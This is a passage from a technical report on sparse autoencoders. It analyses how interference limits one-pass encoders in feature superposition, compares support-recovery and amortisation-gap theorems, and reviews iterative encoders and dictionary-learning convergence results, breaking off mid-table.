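Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, turned this into a guarantee. Fix the support and the coefficients, none larger than 1, and then draw the atoms independently at random. For a single latent, the probability that the interference exceeds t in size is at most 2 exp(−dt²/(2k)). The probability that it does so for any of the m latents is at most m times as large. To keep that below η, it is enough that

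d ≥ (2k/t²) ln(2m/η).

This is Vompa's first lemma for the case without noise. With noise, part of the tolerance t has to be set aside for it. A corollary covers the support: if no latent is off by more than t, a threshold separates active from inactive latents as long as z_min is greater than 2t. Setting t to half of z_min gives

d ≥ (8k/z_min²) ln(2m/η).

So for coefficients within a fixed range, on the order of k log m dimensions are enough. Doubling the number of active atoms then doubles the number of dimensions needed, rather than quadrupling it as in the worst case.

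This guarantee means that for any given support, most random dictionaries work, but it doesn't ensure that a single dictionary works for every support at once. That stronger guarantee brings back a requirement close to k², even for encoders other than the transposed dictionary. For synthetic data, the weaker guarantee is usually the relevant one, because the generator draws its supports independently of its atoms. If the overall failure rate is 1 per cent, at most one dictionary in ten can fail on more than 10 per cent of its data points. The guarantee doesn't cover atoms that point in similar directions and also tend to fire together, because their interference adds up instead of cancelling.

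Earlier work had already shown that thresholding usually does much better than its worst case. *Average Performance Analysis for Thresholding* (Schnass and Vandergheynst, 2007) showed that it can succeed with high probability even when the number of active atoms is of the same order as the dimension. Its condition uses the 2-Babel function, which sums the squares of an atom's overlaps with other atoms, whereas Tropp's cumulative coherence sums their absolute values because it is meant for the worst case. *Average Case Analysis of Sparse Recovery with Thresholding* (Golbabaee and Vandergheynst, 2008) also made the positions and sizes of the coefficients random, and again found that thresholding tolerates many more active atoms than earlier bounds allowed.

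For a fixed dictionary, the usual condition of this kind is that kμ² log m is below a constant times (z_min/z_max)². *Submatrices with non-uniformly selected random supports and insights into sparse approximation* (2020) states this condition and extends it to atoms that are active with unequal probabilities. Its signals have random signs, so interference averages out even though the dictionary is fixed, an advantage that non-negative codes lack.

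Fletcher, Rangan and Goyal (2008), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions on Sparsity Pattern Recovery*, analysed a rule that keeps the k latents with the largest inner products in absolute value. For non-negative codes this is nearly the same as a TopK encoder with W = Aᵀ. For a random dictionary, the rule finds the right support with a probability that approaches one as k and m grow, provided that

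d > 8 × (1 + SNR)/SNR × (1/MAR) × k ln(m − k).

SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, the energy of Az divided by the energy of the noise. Noise multiplies the total variance affecting a latent by (1 + SNR)/SNR, which is 2 when signal and noise have equal energy and 1.01 when the signal has 100 times more. As the noise shrinks, this factor approaches 1 and cleaner data eventually stops helping, because the interference remains.

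MAR is the smallest squared coefficient divided by the average squared coefficient. It equals 1 when all active coefficients are the same size and can be very small otherwise. With ten coefficients drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, for example, the smallest is typically about 0.09. This makes MAR about 0.025, so the formula requires 40 times as many dimensions as it does for equal coefficients.

Fletcher and colleagues also proved that at any fixed SNR and MAR, every method, even one that tries all possible supports, needs on the order of k log(m − k) dimensions. Thresholding therefore needs only a constant factor more dimensions than the best possible method. Compared with the lasso, the L1-penalised problem that FISTA solves, the factor is at most 4/MAR when there is little noise. They consider the lasso's main advantage to be that it can detect small coefficients. But even a factor of 4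 matters a lot when the number of dimensions is fixed.

### An example with 16,384 atoms

The following calculation is original to this report. It assumes random atoms with the dimensions of SynthSAEBench (d = 768 and m = 16,384), active coefficients all equal to 1, no noise, and a threshold of ½.

For k = 20, the interference on an inactive latent has a standard deviation of √(20/768) = 0.161, so the threshold of 0.5 is 3.10 standard deviations away. A normal variable exceeds that with probability 0.00097, and there are 16,364 inactive latents, so about 16 of them fire incorrectly. An active latent fails to fire if interference lowers it by more than 0.5. This is about as likely for each latent, but there are only 20 active latents, so on average about 0.02 of them fail to fire.

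| k | Standard deviation of interference | Chance that an inactive latent fires | Expected false positives | Expected misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.081 | 3 in 10 billion | about 0 | about 0 |
| 10 | 0.114 | 6 in a million | 0.1 | about 0 |
| 20 | 0.161 | 0.1% | 16 | 0.01 |
| 34 | 0.210 | 0.9% | 143 | 0.3 |

The worst-case condition only covers supports up to k = 2. The largest overlap among the 134 million pairs of atoms is about 0.21, so k has to be below ½(1 + 1/0.21) = 2.9. Vompa's lemma guarantees k = 6 with a failure probability of 1 per cent. By the normal approximation, the true limit at that failure rate is k = 8. Vompa tested a similar approximation on dictionaries of up to 4,096 atoms, with 40,000 simulated inputs per setting, and found that it became accurate as failures became rare.

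At k = 34 there are four times as many false positives as active atoms, partly because a threshold of ½ is too low when nearly all latents are inactive. Raising it to 0.75 cuts the false positives from 143 to about 3, but the encoder then misses about 4 active atoms. A TopK encoder that keeps 34 latents would do about as well, with three or four errors of each kind. With either change, the encoder still finds nearly 90 per cent of the active atoms but almost never gets the whole support right. With the threshold at ½, getting the whole support right on 99 per cent of inputs would take about 3,200 dimensions, compared with only 420 by the rule of thumb for FISTA.

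Noise adds to the variance of the interference. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each coordinate, the total standard deviation at k = 10 rises from 0.114 to √(0.114² + 0.1²) = 0.152, and the number of false positives rises from 0.1 to 8. An encoder that makes few errors without noise may therefore tolerate very little of it.

The example leaves out SynthSAEBench's varying coefficients, unequal frequencies and hierarchy, so it shows only how much interference to expect from the dimensions.

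### What the bias does

In a ReLU encoder the bias sets the threshold. With a bias of −τ, latent i outputs aᵢᵀx − τ if this is positive and zero otherwise. Without a bias, every inactive latent with even slightly positive interference would fire. In the example, about half of the inactive latents would do so, giving more than 8,000 false positives per input.

The bias also lowers the output of every latent that fires. With τ = 0.5 and no interference, a coefficient of 1 becomes 0.5 and a coefficient of 3 becomes 2.5. Rescaling can't undo this, because the first output would have to be multiplied by 2 and the second by 1.2. Papyan and colleagues point out that a ReLU with a negative bias is non-negative soft thresholding, which removes small values and moves the rest towards zero. Hard thresholding removes small values and leaves the rest unchanged, as JumpReLU and TopK do.

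In their analysis, hard and soft thresholding find the support under the same condition, but soft thresholding has a larger bound on the coefficient error, by an amount that depends on τ. They suggest that networks use ReLU anyway because the jump in hard thresholding makes training harder. Someone who needs accurate values can use the encoder only to find the support, then fit the coefficients of those atoms by least squares. Without noise, this recovers the coefficients exactly if the support is right and its atoms are linearly independent.

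When coefficients are non-negative, the bias can also correct for average interference. In a fixed dictionary, a latent whose atom overlaps positively with many others receives interference that is positive on average, and the bias can subtract that average. But a bias that only does this isn't low enough to keep the inactive latents at zero, and lowering it further shrinks the active ones. A ReLU encoder therefore has a trade-off between accurate values and a correct support. The three main theorems about autoencoders differ in how they balance the two.

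### Three theorems about autoencoders

Arpit and colleagues chose the bias that centres the interference. They assumed that coefficients are independent of one another, and that each is either zero or a positive number no larger than some maximum l. Their ReLU encoder has the bias

bᵢ = −aᵢᵀE[x] + E[zᵢ],

where E stands for the average over the data. After this correction latent i receives zᵢ + Σ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩(zⱼ − E[zⱼ]), so its interference averages zero. Their theorem bounds the average absolute error of the code. The bound as they print it includes a term that grows with the overlaps between atoms and makes the guarantee stronger. This can't be right in general, since it would make exact recovery of the coefficients almost certain in the example above, even at k = 34.

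In their discussion Arpit and colleagues drop the term for small overlaps, and what is left agrees with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for sums of independent, bounded variables. For each latent, the probability of an error larger than t is at most

2 exp(−2t²/(l² Σ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩²)),

where the sum now includes all the other atoms, active or not. Adding up these probabilities over the m latents bounds the chance that any of them is off by more than t.

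This is still a weak guarantee, because it takes no account of how rarely each atom is active. Arpit and colleagues tested their encoder with 200 atoms in 180 dimensions, each active 2 per cent of the time with a coefficient between 0 and 1. In this setting, an atom's squared overlaps add up to about 0.11. For an error of 0.1, the formula gives a bound of 1.7 per latent, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. They nevertheless measured an error rate of only 0.21 per cent, counting an estimate as wrong if it was off by more than 0.1 and giving zero and non-zero coefficients equal weight. The encoder did well because the interference has a standard deviation of only about 0.03.

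The predicted biases and weight scale worked better than the others tested. With a dictionary of strongly overlapping atoms, the error rate was 46 per cent. These tests measure how accurately the encoder recovers the latents' values, not whether it recovers the support. Many inactive latents still have small positive outputs, so finding the support requires discarding outputs below a cut-off.

Rangamani, Mukherjee and colleagues (2017), in *Sparse coding and autoencoders*, went for the support instead. They also allowed the encoder to be slightly wrong, with each row of W within a distance r of its atom. The active coefficients lie between a and b and have mean z̄. The bias is

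bᵢ = −2z̄k(r + μ).

An overlap between a row of W and another atom is at most r + μ, so the interference on an inactive latent averages at most z̄k(r + μ). The bias is twice that. By Hoeffding's inequality, an inactive latent stays silent with probability at least

1 − exp(−2kz̄²/(b − a)²).

The proof treats one inactive latent at a time. To cover all of them at once, the failure probability has to be multiplied by about m. An active latent is certain to fire if its coefficient outweighs both the bias and the worst possible interference, which requires

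(1 − r)a ≥ (b + 2z̄)k(r + μ).

This requirement limits k much as the worst-case condition does. With a perfect encoder and equal coefficients, it becomes k ≤ 1/(3μ), which is stricter than the worst-case limit of about 1/(2μ). The probabilistic part of the theorem helps only if the average coefficient is less than half the maximum. Otherwise the bias is at least as large as any interference could be, so inactive latents can't fire. The theorem is more useful for showing that an encoder can find the right support before it has learned the dictionary exactly, which proofs about training depend on.

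In their simulations, Rangamani and colleagues replaced the factor 2 in the bias with 0.3 so that the encoder would recover a large part of the support. They used up to 4,096 random atoms in 100 dimensions, with about one or two active at a time and coefficients between 1 and 10. With two active atoms and the largest dictionary, a factor of 2 would give a bias of roughly −10 and set nearly every hidden unit to zero. A factor of 0.3 gives a bias of about −1.5.

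The most detailed of the three results comes from Nguyen, Wong and Hegde (2019), in *Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models*. It compares ReLU with hard thresholding and allows for noise with a standard deviation of order 1/√d in each coordinate. The rows of W have to be within a distance r of their atoms, where r is at most a small constant divided by log d. The encoder then finds the support with high probability, meaning that the chance of failure shrinks faster than any power of 1/d, in these cases:

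- **Signed codes with hard thresholding.** Coefficients are independent and average zero. Overlaps are at most 1/log²d, and k can be as large as d/log d. The threshold is half the smallest coefficient, the bias is zero, and the encoder gets the signs right too.
- **Non-negative codes with ReLU.** Overlaps are at most r/k, and k is at most of order 1/r². The bias has to lie between −(1 − r)z_min + z_max r√k and −z_max r√k.
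- **Non-negative codes with hard thresholding.** The limits on overlaps and k are the same as for ReLU, but the threshold is half the smallest coefficient and the bias is zero.

The ReLU bias has to be negative enough to zero out inactive latents but not so negative that it zeroes out weak active ones. With r = 0.1 and coefficients of 1, any bias between −0.7 and −0.2 works for k = 4. The range narrows as k grows and is empty above k = 20. As the weights improve, a bias closer to zero is enough, which also reduces shrinkage, while hard thresholding needs no bias at any stage.

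Signed codes are allowed many more active atoms than non-negative ones, which ought to be easier, because the proof bounds interference differently in the two cases. When coefficients are independent and have random signs, their interference mostly cancels, even in a fixed dictionary. For non-negative codes, the proof doesn't rely on any cancellation. Nguyen and colleagues call the resulting limit on k rather restrictive and say that it may be a weakness of their analysis.

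None of the three cases covers a dictionary as crowded as the one in the example. If the constants are 1, the condition for signed codes requires overlaps below about 0.02 in 768 dimensions, but 16,384 atoms can't all have overlaps below 0.035. The theorem also assumes that m is at most a constant multiple of d. For data like SynthSAEBench, the calculation for random atoms is a better guide than any of these theorems, although it gives no formal guarantee for a particular dictionary.

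### When another encoder beats the transposed dictionary

The transposed dictionary is a natural choice for W, but it treats all sources of interference alike. If some atoms are active much more often than others, an encoder can do better by prioritizing avoiding interference from the frequent ones.

Suppose that atom i has an overlap of 0.15 with an atom f that is active on 40 per cent of inputs with a coefficient of 5. Latent i then receives 0.75 of interference whenever f is active and none from it otherwise. The bias can subtract only the average, 0.3, which is wrong in both cases. A different row of W can remove the interference altogether. With ρ standing for the overlap, take

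wᵢ = (aᵢ − ρa_f)/(1 − ρ²).

This row has an inner product of 1 with its own atom and 0 with a_f. It is slightly longer than aᵢ, so the variance of the interference from all other atoms is multiplied by 1/(1 − ρ²), an increase of about 2 per cent.

The same trick works for many frequent atoms at once. In a variant of the example with k = 34, 20 of the active atoms always come from a group of 100 frequent ones, and the other 14 come from the rest of the dictionary. The transposed dictionary still produces about 143 false positives at a threshold of ½. An encoder can instead make each row orthogonal to every frequent atom other than the one that row detects. This uses up 100 of the 768 dimensions, but only the 14 active rare atoms still interfere. The standard deviation of the interference falls from 0.210 to √(14/668) = 0.145, and the number of false positives falls to between 4 and 5.

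In general, let C be the covariance matrix of the input to latent i, excluding the contribution of its own atom aᵢ. Among rows whose inner product with aᵢ is 1, C⁻¹aᵢ/(aᵢᵀC⁻¹aᵢ) has the least variance from interference and noise. If all atoms are equally frequent and spread evenly over the space, C is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so the best row is close to aᵢ. The more uneven the frequencies, the further the best row moves from the atom.

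Signal processing researchers used this freedom long before sparse autoencoders. *Average Performance Analysis for Thresholding* characterises "sensing dictionaries", which replace the transposed dictionary in the encoder to improve its average performance, and tests them numerically. Unequal frequencies may also partly explain why linear classifiers, which could choose their own directions, detected the frequent atoms in SynthSAEBench so accurately. An SAE can use the same freedom if it learns its encoder and decoder separately, but the autoencoders in the three theorems can't because their encoder is always the transpose of their decoder.

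## What a single encoder pass cannot do

An encoder that learns its own rows can avoid some of the interference that affects the transposed dictionary. But it still has to distinguish m latents using only d data dimensions, which limits the accuracy of a single pass whatever the weights.

### Reading every code with one linear map

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two assumptions that people often treat as one. Linear representation means that the data are sums of atoms, x = Az. Linear accessibility means that a linear map can also read the coefficients back. Compressed sensing calls this map a decoder, but in a sparse autoencoder the encoder matrix W does the job. Garg and colleagues require that

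|(WAz)ᵢ − zᵢ| < ε for every latent i

and for every code z with at most k non-zero entries, all between −1 and 1. They allow any dictionary and any W, so their bounds apply to the best possible pair.

For linear decoding, d of order k² log m is provably enough, and d of order (k²/log k) log(m/k) is provably necessary. A non-linear method such as basis pursuit needs d of order only k log(m/k), and it recovers the code exactly.

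For a million features with 100 active, setting all constants to 1 gives about 920 dimensions for non-linear decoding and about 20,000 for linear decoding. These figures only illustrate the scaling, because the lower bound holds only for ε above √5 × k^1.5/√m, which is 2.24 here, and an encoder that always outputs zero is never off by more than 1. With ten active features, ε only has to exceed 0.07, and the formulas give about 115 dimensions for non-linear decoding and 500 for linear decoding. Garg and colleagues don't consider the condition a serious restriction, because they are mainly interested in k of order log m, or about 14 for a million features.

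The constants matter too. To show that k² log m dimensions are enough, Garg and colleagues use random atoms whose overlaps are all below ε/k, so any k overlaps sum to at most ε. Such a dictionary exists once d is about 4k² ln(m)/ε². For a million features and ε = ½, that is about 22,000 dimensions with ten active features. With 100 active features it is about 2.2 million, more than the one million needed to give every feature its own dimension.

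### Why the requirement grows with k²

Overlapping atoms do no harm if the rows of W avoid the overlap, so the lower bound can't be proved just by showing that too many atoms in too few dimensions must overlap. Garg and colleagues construct an extreme case by adding one long vector to every atom and a different long vector to every row. Any two atoms can then have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, while each row has a similarity of only about 0.1 with its own atom. The codes are still readable with order k² log m dimensions.

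Such an encoder would be fragile in practice. With unit-length atoms, its rows have length about 10 and so amplify noise tenfold. When Garg and colleagues restrict both atoms and rows to lengths near 1 and make ε small, each row must point along its own atom, and different atoms must be nearly orthogonal.

The proof therefore uses the matrix G = WA, whose entry Gᵢⱼ is what latent i receives when atom j is active with coefficient 1. The diagonal entries must be within ε of 1. The rank of G is at most d because the data has d dimensions. An off-diagonal entry counts as large if its absolute value is above ε/k.

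1. No row can have 2k large entries. At least k of them would have the same sign, and a code that activated exactly those k atoms would give an inactive latent more than ε of interference.
2. A matrix close to the identity must have high rank. Noga Alon proved that an n-by-n matrix with ones on the diagonal and all other entries below δ has rank at least of order log n/(δ² log(1/δ)), provided that δ lies between 1/√n and ½. With δ = ε/k and ε fixed, this is of order (k²/log k) log n. If d is smaller than that, every group of n atoms contains a pair with a large entry.
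3. Apply this to all groups of m/(4k + 1) atoms. Draw a graph with one point per atom and a line between two atoms whenever one interferes strongly with the other's latent. Every group of that size contains at least one line. By Turán's theorem, which limits how many lines a graph can have without containing a large fully connected group, there must then be at least 2km lines in total.
4. These lines correspond to at least 2km large entries in m rows, so some row has at least 2k of them. This contradicts the first step, so d can't be that small.

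Turán's theorem is essential because Alon's bound, applied once to the whole matrix, yields only one large entry. The resulting requirement is of order log m and does not depend on k.

### Why a bias and an activation function barely help

Garg and colleagues consider an encoder that only has to find the support, using binary features whose coefficients are all 0 or 1. Each latent has its own threshold and must exceed it exactly when its atom is active. Even then, the required dimension is at least of order (k²/log k) log(m/k).

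The proof is almost the same. After rescaling so that the diagonal of G is 1, a row with 2k entries above 1/k in absolute value has k of the same sign. Those k atoms can push an inactive latent over its threshold if the entries are positive, or keep an active latent below it if they are negative. The published proof covers only the positive case, but raising the cut-off from 1/k to 2/k makes it work for the negative case too. The theorem is stated for k < √m, but the proof needs m to be above roughly 4k³, so it doesn't cover the example with 100 active features out of a million either.

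The result extends to encoders with a bias and an activation function such as ReLU. These functions never decrease as their input grows, so if the output separates active from inactive cases, a threshold on the linear readout does too. The result doesn't cover TopK, because its cut-off changes from one input to the next.

A ReLU can still improve recovery in ways that don't appear in the bounds, which ignore constant factors. For the three atoms in the plane, a ReLU allows exact recovery whenever only one atom is active, which no linear map can do.

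### The amortisation gap theorem

O'Neill and colleagues require more than a small error. They study the amortisation gap, which is the accuracy a fixed encoder loses compared with per-sample inference. They prove that a one-layer encoder has a non-zero gap when codes have up to k active atoms, with k at least 2, and the dictionary has more atoms than dimensions but still allows compressed sensing to recover the codes.

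For non-negative coefficients, the proof goes as follows:

1. Let G = WA again. Its rank is at most d, which is less than m.
2. Activate atom 1 alone with coefficient s₁. Latent 1 has to receive exactly s₁, and every other latent has to receive zero or less so that ReLU silences it. The same applies to atom 2 with coefficient s₂.
3. Activate both atoms. The pre-activations are linear, so latent 1 now receives s₁ plus its input from atom 2, which is zero or negative.
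4. Latent 1 must still output exactly s₁, so its input from atom 2 has to be zero.
5. Repeating this for every pair makes all off-diagonal entries of G zero. G is then a diagonal matrix with non-zero diagonal entries, so its rank is m, which contradicts the first step.

In the plane, the row for the first latent would have to be orthogonal to both a₂ and a₃. Only the zero vector is orthogonal to both, and a latent with a zero row can't respond to its own atom.

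O'Neill and colleagues leave out the bias, but including it doesn't change the conclusion. Latent 1 has the same bias whether or not atom 2 is active, so atom 2 still has to contribute zero to it. The argument also applies to JumpReLU and TopK, because they leave the values of the surviving latents unchanged.

### What the theorem does not rule out

The theorem shows that the gap is above zero, but not how large it is. In the earlier example of 16,384 random atoms in 768 dimensions, the transposed dictionary almost always finds the right support when five atoms are active, but its coefficient values are typically off by about 7 per cent. This encoder therefore fails the theorem's standard on nearly every input.

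Allowing some error greatly reduces the number of dimensions needed. With a million features and ten active, recovering every code exactly takes a million dimensions. If errors of up to ½ are acceptable, the construction by Garg and colleagues needs about 22,000.

Requiring exact values on most codes instead of all of them helps much less. With random atoms, a nonzero row of W can be orthogonal to at most d − 1 of the other atoms, which is 767 out of 16,383 in the same example. If two random atoms are active, both values can therefore be exact at most about 5 per cent of the time.

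The proof also has a problem with signs. The theorem allows negative coefficients, but the proof requires the encoder to output their absolute values. O'Neill and colleagues justify this by the sign ambiguity of sparse coding, but that ambiguity only lets a learner flip an atom's sign across the whole data set at once. A learner that dropped each coefficient's sign couldn't reconstruct the data.

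With signed codes, the requirement is also impossible to meet for a reason unrelated to rank. If a latent without a bias receives 3 when its coefficient is 3, it receives −3 when the coefficient is −3, and ReLU turns that into 0. This happens even with orthogonal atoms and as many dimensions as atoms, so the proof as written doesn't show that superposition causes the failure for signed codes. The rank argument is sound for non-negative codes. It also holds for signed codes if each atom has two latents, one per sign, because an active latent's input must still not depend on the other atoms.

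### How the results fit together

Rangamani et al. and Nguyen et al. had already proved that one-layer encoders can find the right support. O'Neill et al. argue that their amortisation gap theorem doesn't contradict these results, because it requires exact recovery of every allowed code. The earlier proofs assume weights close to the true dictionary and codes drawn from a random distribution, and they accept approximate recovery or a small chance of failure.

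The difference in weights matters least of these differences, because the rank argument applies to every W, including the transposed dictionary. The earlier theorems avoid the contradiction mainly because they do not require exact values.

Shi and colleagues similarly note that bounds in the wider literature that seem to conflict often assume different decoders, feature distributions or permitted errors. The table compares results for the noiseless case, with coefficients in a fixed range. It omits constants except in the first two rows.

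| Codes | What must be right | Passes | Dimensions | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every code | Exact values | One | At least m | O'Neill and colleagues |
| More than half, with two random atoms active | Exact values | One | More than about m/2 | Counting orthogonal atoms |
| Every code | Values within ε | One | At least (k²/log k) log(m/k); k² log m is enough | Garg and colleagues |
| Every code | Support, for binary features | One | Same as the row above | Garg and colleagues |
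| Most codes | Support | One | k log m is enough | Vompa |
| Every code | Exact values | Many | k log(m/k) is enough | Compressed sensing |

A benchmark that scores exact coefficients sets a standard that no one-layer encoder can meet in superposition.

### Correcting the first pass

Per-sample methods start much like a one-layer encoder. They then reconstruct the input from the estimated code and use the residual, the part that the reconstruction missed, to improve the estimate. The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) repeats the update

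z ← S(z + ηAᵀ(x − Az)).

Here η is a step size. For non-negative codes, S subtracts an amount set by the L1 penalty and replaces negative results with zero. If z starts at zero, the first update is S(ηAᵀx), which is a ReLU encoder with a negative bias. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) uses this to interpret the ReLU sparse autoencoder as a single learned step of sparse coding.

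The code (3, 1, 0) for the three atoms in the plane shows what the later steps add. The data point is x = (2.5, 0.866). With η = 1 and no penalty, since there is no noise, the updates are:

| Pass | Residual before the update | Aᵀ times the residual | New code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2.5, 0.866) | (2.5, −0.5, −2) | (2.5, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 0.866) | (0, 0.75, −0.75) | (2.5, 0.75, 0) |
| 3 | (0.375, 0.217) | (0.375, 0, −0.375) | (2.875, 0.75, 0) |
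| 4 | (0, 0.217) | (0, 0.188, −0.188) | (2.875, 0.938, 0) |

The first pass is the encoder ReLU(Aᵀx), which misses the second atom as before. Subtracting 2.5a₁ from the data point removes most of the interference, so the second latent fires on the next pass. The support is correct from then on, and each pass halves the remaining error.

Each pass has the same limits as a one-layer encoder, but the residual depends on which latents fired in earlier passes. Together, the passes can apply a different linear map for each support, so the rank argument no longer applies.

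FISTA speeds this up with momentum. It computes each correction at a point extrapolated from the last two estimates, which improves the upper bound on the error in the loss after t steps from order 1/t to order 1/t².

### Learned and greedy versions

Learned ISTA (LISTA) turns a fixed number of ISTA steps into the layers of a neural network and trains their matrices and thresholds. According to Barin-Pacela and colleagues, 10 to 20 such layers can match the solution quality that FISTA reaches in more than 100 iterations. LISTA is still amortised, because it applies the same trained network to every input, but its later layers can correct early mistakes.

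Matching pursuit repeatedly picks the atom with the largest inner product with the residual and subtracts its contribution. For the data point above, it first picks a₁ with coefficient 2.5 and then, if coefficients can't be negative, a₂ with 0.75. Orthogonal matching pursuit also refits all the chosen coefficients after each pick, so it reaches (3, 1, 0) exactly at the second step. Both greedy methods can pick a wrong atom, and neither discards it later.

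*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduces MP-SAE, a sparse autoencoder that uses matching pursuit as its encoder and trains the dictionary through all of the matching pursuit steps. Each step normally adds one atom, so the number of steps should match the number of active atoms, which is unknown for real data.

Vompa designed IHT-SAE, named after iterative hard thresholding, to separate the two numbers. It starts with the output of a TopK encoder and repeats

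ẑ ← TopK(ẑ + ηₙDᵀ(x − Dẑ)),

followed by a ReLU. The step sizes ηₙ are learned, and the corrections use the decoder D, so they need no extra matrices. With k = 2 and a step size of 1, the second pass in the worked example is exactly one such correction. Unlike ISTA, the method doesn't shrink the coefficients that it keeps.

Vompa reports better support recovery on synthetic data and tests the method on two pretrained models, the image encoder CLIP and the language model Qwen3-4B. All the autoencoders were limited to 32 active latents. The loss columns show how much the cross-entropy loss rose when reconstructions replaced the original activations, averaged over three training runs.

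| Encoder | Variance explained, CLIP | Added loss, CLIP | Added loss, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, no corrections | 70.0% | 0.056 | 0.100 |
| IHT-SAE, 4 corrections | 75.1% | 0.029 | 0.098 |
| IHT-SAE, 8 corrections | 75.8% | 0.023 | 0.125 |
| IHT-SAE, 16 corrections | 75.8% | 0.026 | 0.132 |
| MP-SAE, 32 steps | 76.2% | 0.020 | 0.041 |

On CLIP, four corrections halved the added loss, and more than eight brought no clear benefit. On Qwen3-4B, four corrections made almost no difference and more made things worse, while MP-SAE cut the added loss by more than half. Vompa attributes this to a few extremely large coefficients in the language model, which a greedy method can remove before it looks for smaller ones. The reconstruction score did not reveal these differences, since every encoder explained about 99.9 per cent of the variance on Qwen3-4B.

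Extra passes also take time. Each IHT-SAE correction takes about as long as a full pass through a TopK autoencoder. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a trained encoder processes about 1.8 million tokens per second, compared with 13,000 for orthogonal matching pursuit on the same graphics processor. The slower speed is acceptable for checking a few thousand synthetic points, but a serious drawback for processing billions of activations.

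Researchers also disagree about whether a stronger encoder is desirable for interpreting neural networks. A neuron in the next layer has only a linear map, a bias and an activation function, so it can't directly use a feature that takes many passes to read. A powerful encoder might therefore find features that the network doesn't use. O'Neill and colleagues consider this view too restrictive, because the activations result from many rounds of attention and feed-forward computation. Evidence from language models is mixed. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) describes earlier tests on Gemma-2-2B in which MP-SAEs reconstructed activations better than one-pass encoders but did worse on sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents are enough to detect a known concept.

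## When training finds the true dictionary

The theorems about support recovery assume weights that are already close to the true dictionary. A sparse autoencoder usually starts from random weights and has to learn the atoms from the data. Researchers first proved that training converges when the weights start near the true dictionary. Since 2025, they have also studied random starts and how training fails.

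### Starting close to the answer

Alternating minimisation starts with a guess at the dictionary, uses it to estimate the codes, uses those codes to re-estimate the dictionary, and repeats. For years this heuristic outperformed the algorithms that came with proofs. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2015) then proved in *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding* that versions of it work. Their decoding step is a one-layer encoder, which multiplies the data by the transpose of the current dictionary and sets small values to zero. One of their algorithms stays efficient for almost as many active atoms as the coherence test for unique codes allows, about 1/(2μ), and needs fewer samples than earlier methods with guarantees.

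Rangamani and colleagues studied an autoencoder's reconstruction loss near the true dictionary. They proved that the average gradient there is tiny if k is below √m and if both the overlaps between atoms and the distance from each row of W to its atom are below about 1/k². With ten active atoms, each row would have to be within about 0.01 of its atom. A small gradient is partly expected when the rows are already that close. The theorem doesn't show that there is a minimum nearby, although their simulations suggest one.

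Nguyen and colleagues proved that gradient descent converges. Their version rescales each row to unit length after every step and assumes infinitely many fresh samples. The simplest case, with one active atom and hard thresholding, shows why it works. The average update to row wᵢ is proportional to

pᵢλ(aᵢ − λwᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that atom i is active and λ is the inner product of wᵢ and aᵢ. This pulls the row towards its atom and stops when the two are equal. With more active atoms, interference adds an error that doesn't go away, so the rows only reach a neighbourhood of the atoms. Until then, each step at least halves the total squared error.

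Training must start with each weight vector within a small constant divided by log d of its atom, the same condition as in Nguyen and colleagues' support theorem. In 768 dimensions, 1/log d is about 0.15, while a random unit vector is typically about 1.4 away from any given atom. A ReLU encoder also needs a changing bias. No fixed bias satisfies both the support theorem and the convergence proof, so Nguyen and colleagues shrink it by a constant factor at each step.

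Another experiment used more distant starts on very easy data, with ten atoms in 784 dimensions and only one active at a time. A ReLU autoencoder started from a perturbed copy of the true dictionary, the principal components of the data, or random weights. With little noise, the reconstruction loss fell to a low level even from random weights. But training did not reach the true atoms from either the principal components or random weights.

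### Starting from random weights

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, proved a recovery theorem that doesn't need a good start. Their method, Group Bias Adaptation, directly controls how often each latent fires. It divides the latents into groups with different target firing rates, by default ten groups with targets from 10 per cent down to 0.1 per cent. Training then works as follows:

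1. Scale each data point to unit length, and use an ordinary optimiser to reduce the reconstruction error without changing the encoder biases.
2. Every 50 steps, measure how often each latent has fired and its largest pre-activation.
3. If a latent fires more often than its target, lower its bias by a small fraction of that largest pre-activation, but never below −1.
4. If it fires on fewer than one input in a million, raise its bias by a small fraction of its group's average largest pre-activation, but never above 0.

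The bias of a latent between these two limits does not change, so the target is an upper bound. The groups allow some latents to learn common atoms and others to learn rare ones.

The theorem covers a simpler version with one group, a fixed bias and a smooth function in place of ReLU. The atoms are random Gaussian vectors. With high probability, at least one latent converges to each atom within a constant number of steps. The main conditions are:

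- Each data point has a small, fixed number of active atoms at most, with non-negative coefficients.
- On the points where one atom is active, any other given atom is active on a share far below 1/√m. For 4,096 atoms, 1/√m is 1.6 per cent.
- All atoms are about equally frequent, up to logarithmic factors, and each is strongly active often enough.
- The firing rate p is well above 1/m, but well below both d/m and a limit that depends on the coefficients. With three equal coefficients, that limit is m^(−2/3).
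- There are at least about m(1/p)^(1/h²) latents. Here h is a coefficient size that every atom reaches on a non-negligible share of its points, once the codes have unit length.

The last condition replaces the good start with enough random latents that at least one will happen to point clearly more towards a given atom than towards any other. If the k active atoms have equal coefficients, 1/h² is k, so the number of latents required grows exponentially with the number of active atoms. For 384 atoms with three active and p = 0.01, this requires 384 million latents.

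In simulations, Chen and colleagues recovered all the atoms with at most three latents per atom. The proof requires more, which they attribute to a simplification that makes the latents' outputs too small to affect one another, so many latents can learn the same atom. In ordinary training, once one latent has learned an atom, its output removes that atom from the reconstruction error, and the others can learn something else.

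The limit on co-occurrence seems to matter in practice. With 256 atoms in 48 dimensions, recovery fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√m. SynthSAEBench exceeds this limit, because its most frequent atoms fire far more often than 1/√m, which is 0.8 per cent there.

The table compares what the four papers assume. Here r is the distance between a row and its atom.

| Result | Distance from the true dictionary | Active atoms | Samples |
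|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | Close | Almost 1/(2μ) | Finite; fewer than earlier methods |
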